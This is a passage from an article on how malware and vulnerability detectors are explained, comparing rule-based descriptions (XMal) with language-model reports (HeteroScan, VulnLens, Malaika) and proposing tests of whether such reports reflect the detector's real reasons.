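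XMal turns the features into text with hand-written rules. It looks up each feature in a database based on Android's developer documentation, so the permission to read the user's contacts becomes "Collect contacts". It merges similar phrases and puts them in a sensible order, for instance with collecting data before sending it. Finally, it converts the phrases into descriptions of malicious behaviour, using ten basic behaviours that the researchers compiled from many malware samples.

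This last step can add information that the detector didn't have. For an app from the Opfake family, the key features were permission to send text messages, permission to read the phone's state, a function that opens a web connection, and one that looks up the mobile operator. XMal described the app as texting premium-rate numbers and sending device information to a remote server. None of the four features identifies a phone number or shows that any information leaves the phone. The description fits Opfake because it draws on prior knowledge of how such malware behaves. A harmless messaging app wrongly flagged for the same four features would get the same description.

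### Comparing XMal's text with experts' reports

Wu and colleagues scored the descriptions by splitting them and the experts' accounts into "concepts", such as "system startup" and "access the Internet", then calculating F1 from the concepts in common. For an app from the Adrd family, which steals information, the experts' account had six concepts. XMal's text contained five of them and no others, so precision was 1, recall was 5/6 and F1 was 0.91. It left out that Adrd downloads further components.

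The researchers had to judge whether two phrases meant the same thing. In the Adrd example, they matched stealing information with collecting information on the device, although that difference may separate malware from an ordinary app. They accepted a description as consistent with the experts' account only if three of them agreed.

The reference for 160 of the 170 test samples combined published accounts of the malware family with an expert team's own analysis. A family account can mention behaviour that a particular sample lacks. Many families also start when the phone starts, collect data and contact a server, so scoring each description against a different family's account would show how much of the agreement is specific to the sample's family.

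Wu and colleagues also used this comparison to choose the number of features in the explanation. On 50 samples with expert reports, the average F1 was 0.75 with four features, 0.92 with six and 0.72 with seven, so they chose six. This brings the text closest to what experts write, but the detector's verdict could depend on a seventh feature. The translation has one advantage over freely written text because every phrase comes from known features. A maintainer can remove the features behind "collect contacts" and see whether the verdict changes.

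### Reports written after the verdict

A language model can describe a suspicious file far more fluently than a set of rules can, even without any information about how the detector works. *What Malware Actually Does* (Andam, Grant and Kaabouch, 2026) describes such a system, HeteroScan, released in November 2026. It runs a Windows program in an isolated environment and records its processes, files, registry keys, network connections and API calls. It then computes 55 numbers from this record, mostly counts and ratios, and three combined tree-based models use them to classify the program. The classifier isn't a deep network, but the same arrangement would work with one.

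After reaching a verdict, HeteroScan sends it to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with the verdict's confidence and the names of the processes, API functions, files, registry keys and network addresses. The model writes a short summary, picks the three most suspicious indicators, suggests a malware family and lists MITRE ATT&CK techniques.

For a sample of njRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers, the language model's output listed process injection (running code inside another program) as the main threat and cited two API functions, `NtProtectVirtualMemory` and `LdrLoadDll`. The classifier had received only numbers based on 133 different API functions, 461 registry keys, three processes and three network connections, not the names of those two functions. Across the training data, the most important features for one of the classifier's three models were the number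 of links between processes and API functions and the number of registry reads.

The report may well be right about njRAT. But if a program called two different functions just as often, the classifier's input would stay the same while the report would have to change. A few hundred extra registry reads could also change the classifier's score without giving the language model anything suspicious to report. Andam and colleagues write that the text describes "the behavioral evidence that the ensemble classifier acted on", but this is true only in the sense that the names and the counts come from the same recording.

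This gap matters most when the classifier is wrong. In the test, the classifier flagged 16 of the 109 benign programs. For each of these, the language model would receive the verdict "malicious" and a list of real events from which to pick three suspicious ones. Andam and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly learned where files came from, because all the malware came from one archive and the benign programs from four other sources. A report on the events in a single file would probably not reveal that shortcut, but an odd-looking attribution might.

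The researchers checked 20 reports, each on a different malware family, against five rules. One rule required a report to mention registry activity if the program had accessed more than 100 keys, and another required it to agree with the classifier's verdict. The reports averaged 4.4 out of 5, and 12 passed every check. The checks can catch omissions and false claims of file encryption, but none tests which features led to the verdict. A language model can also easily agree with a verdict it has just received.

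### Written analysis as an input to the verdict

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reverses this order. It presents VulnLens, a detector of vulnerable C and C++ code that classifies each function after a language model, GPT-5.4, has analysed it. GPT-5.4 writes seven texts about the function, one each on data flow, memory access, the lifetime of objects, arithmetic, control flow, shared state and the use of outside resources. It isn't given the correct label, and its instructions forbid it to call the code safe or vulnerable.

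In one function from the QEMU emulator, the code reads an element of an array and then increases the index. No visible check keeps the index within the array, as the text on memory access stated. VulnLens correctly classified the function as vulnerable, and the developers' repair added such a check. This does not establish that the detector gave its verdict for the reason in the text.

The design leaves another possibility open. The detector converts the code and the texts into lists of numbers, and seven attention steps mix information from the texts into the representation of the code. It then adds the original representation back:

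final representation = average(code after mixing in the texts) + average(code alone)

The classifier can therefore base its verdict on the code and ignore a particular text, or all seven. Trad and colleagues tested how much the texts contribute, using 526 functions of which 266 were vulnerable:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full VulnLens | 75.5% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
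| Trained and tested on code alone | 67.9% | 66.4% | 73.7% | 69.9% |
| Trained with texts, tested without them | 71.3% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 67.1% |
| Texts swapped between functions during training | 62.0% | 59.8% | 75.6% | 66.8% |

The texts clearly help on average, since the full version is 7.6 points more accurate than the one trained on code alone. Withholding them from the trained detector makes it miss many more vulnerable functions, so its output depends on them. But its accuracy without them is 71.3%, still 3.4 points higher than that of the detector trained on code alone. Part of the benefit may come from how training with the texts changed the detector's use of the code, although a 3.4-point difference on 526 functions could also be chance. Trad and colleagues caution that the result of withholding the texts is hard to interpret because the detector was never trained on inputs without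 them.

The F1 scores exaggerate how well the weaker versions perform. A detector that flagged every function would have an F1 of 67.2%, about the same as the scores in the last two rows of the table.

A comparison of two language models gives another reason not to assume that every sentence in a text affected the detector's verdict. Two reviewers rated 97.6% and 99.5% of a sample of GPT-5.4's texts as fully correct. For a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, the figures were 58% and 66%. Yet a detector trained on the smaller model's texts had an F1 of 76.4%, 0.8 points lower than one trained on GPT-5.4's. Many of the partly wrong texts still mentioned the relevant operations, and the detector may have learned to ignore unreliable details.

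None of these tests changes one statement at a time. For the QEMU function, a researcher could edit the memory text to describe a check on the index, leave the code and the other six texts unchanged, and rerun the detector. If the verdict changed to "not vulnerable", the detector had relied on that statement. If it didn't change, the code or another text might supply the same fact. Such edits would attribute the verdict to readable sentences, which HeteroScan's reports can't do because their text never reaches the classifier.

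### Six analysts and one ransomware sample

*Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM* (Fujii and Yamagishi, 2024) provides early evidence on how analysts use such text. Fujii and Yamagishi asked the May 2023 version of GPT-4 to explain each of the 62 functions specific to a sample of Babuk ransomware. The text explained the malware itself, since there was no detector's verdict to explain. With decompiled code, which is more readable than raw machine instructions, the best prompts produced text that covered 10 of the 11 capabilities in a published analysis. With the raw instructions, the best prompt covered only three.

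Six analysts from four organisations then answered questions about the sample using these texts. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave average ratings of 3.83 for fluency, 3.5 for relevance, and 3.17 for both informativeness and practicality. Several thought the texts made the work faster or easier, but the study can't show whether this was true because all six analysts had the texts. It also covers only one sample and a language model that is now more than three years old.

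The most relevant complaint came from P2, a frequent analyst with at least ten years of experience, who found that the texts "forcefully linked unrelated items to malware behavior". Fujii and Yamagishi had chosen a prompt that told GPT-4 to act as a malware analyst and focus on suspicious parts, because it produced the best descriptions. That instruction made the text more like an expert's report, but it also seems to have encouraged false connections. HeteroScan's request for the three most suspicious indicators could encourage similar false connections when a program is harmless.

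P2 and P3, the two most experienced malware analysts, read the texts after their own analysis to see whether they had missed or misunderstood anything. The others read them earlier or used them during the analysis. Reading the text afterwards protects an analyst from adopting its errors, but it saves less time. Participants also disliked switching between the texts and their analysis program, much as the Sandia analysts found explanations outside their main screen of little use. Five of the six worried about sending confidential information, such as a victim's name stored in the malware, to an outside company.

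### Tying each behaviour to the code

Malaika, a system from July 2026, addresses the problem of forced connections by requiring evidence for every behaviour it reports. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Malaika*, built it for Android apps from several language-model agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and choose its next step:

1. Ordinary program analysis finds functions that use sensitive parts of Android or contain suspicious text.
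2. An "Explorer" agent examines such a function and related code, and proposes a behaviour with evidence for it.
3. If the behaviour seems relevant to security, the Explorer searches MITRE ATT&CK for a matching technique.
4. A "Reviewer" agent checks whether the evidence supports the proposal, and returns it for more work if it doesn't.
5. A "Summarizer" agent writes the report and the verdict, using only findings that the Reviewer accepted.

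The researchers compared the techniques in Malaika's reports on 20 apps with those documented for each malware family. The table also includes versions of Malaika with some parts removed, and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running the Opus 4.7 model. The counts are averages over three runs.

| System | Matching techniques | Other techniques | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
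| Malaika | 75 | 37 | 67.6% | 24.6% |
| Without the Reviewer | 78 | 40 | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| Without the ATT&CK search | 45 | 97 | 31.7% | 16.0% |
| Without program-analysis tools | 42 | 121 | 27.9% | 13.2% |
| Claude Code | 159 | 110 | 59.0% | 51.3% |

Malaika reports far fewer unsupported techniques than Claude Code but finds less than half as many of the documented ones. Which tool is better depends on whether an analyst has time to check extra claims. The Reviewer contributes little, since removing it adds only three unmatched techniques, which is within the variation between runs. Most of Malaika's precision comes from the tools that find relevant code and from looking up techniques instead of relying on the model's memory.

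The reference lists apply to whole families, so a technique that doesn't match isn't always an error. In a detailed check of one spyware app, Malaika reported three techniques that weren't on the family's list. One was a real behaviour that the list had missed. Another was capturing what users typed, which Malaika inferred only from the app's permission to draw over other apps. The Reviewer accepted this claim, so a citation to real code doesn't guarantee that the code supports the conclusion.

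Malaika produces its own verdict on an app rather than explaining another detector's. If a security team used it to investigate alerts from a neural network, its reports could give analysts a lot of information about the app but wouldn't explain why the network had flagged it. Qian and colleagues evaluated the reports with benchmarks and partly with a language model as judge, but didn't test them in a trial with analysts.

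### Testing reports against the detector

If a report included the location of its evidence in the code, it would be easier to check against a separate detector. For a report that cites three functions, a maintainer could replace them with benign code, as FINER does, and rerun the detector. A much larger drop in the score than after replacing three random functions would show that the detector depends on the cited functions. If the score stayed the same, the report might still describe the malware correctly, but the tool shouldn't present it as the reason for the alert.

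For a system like HeteroScan, a simpler check is to give the language model the same events twice, once with the verdict "malicious" and once with "benign". If it writes an equally convincing case for each, its text depends heavily on the verdict it receives and would be a poor safeguard against the classifier's mistakes.

Recommended tests of language models in security operations tend not to check whether a model's text matches the reasons for an alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, which covers 20 studies of generative AI among its 87 core studies, recommends measuring invented claims, changes in investigation time, workload, and resistance to instructions that attackers hide in the data, but not this match. The survey classes only a small share of its core studies as field evidence. One of them is a randomised trial of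 Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff, which the survey places in a category for evidence from vendors and preprints.

Such trials can show whether an assistant makes analysts faster or more accurate, but a maintainer who wants to use the assistant's reports to find faults in the detector also needs the replacement tests.
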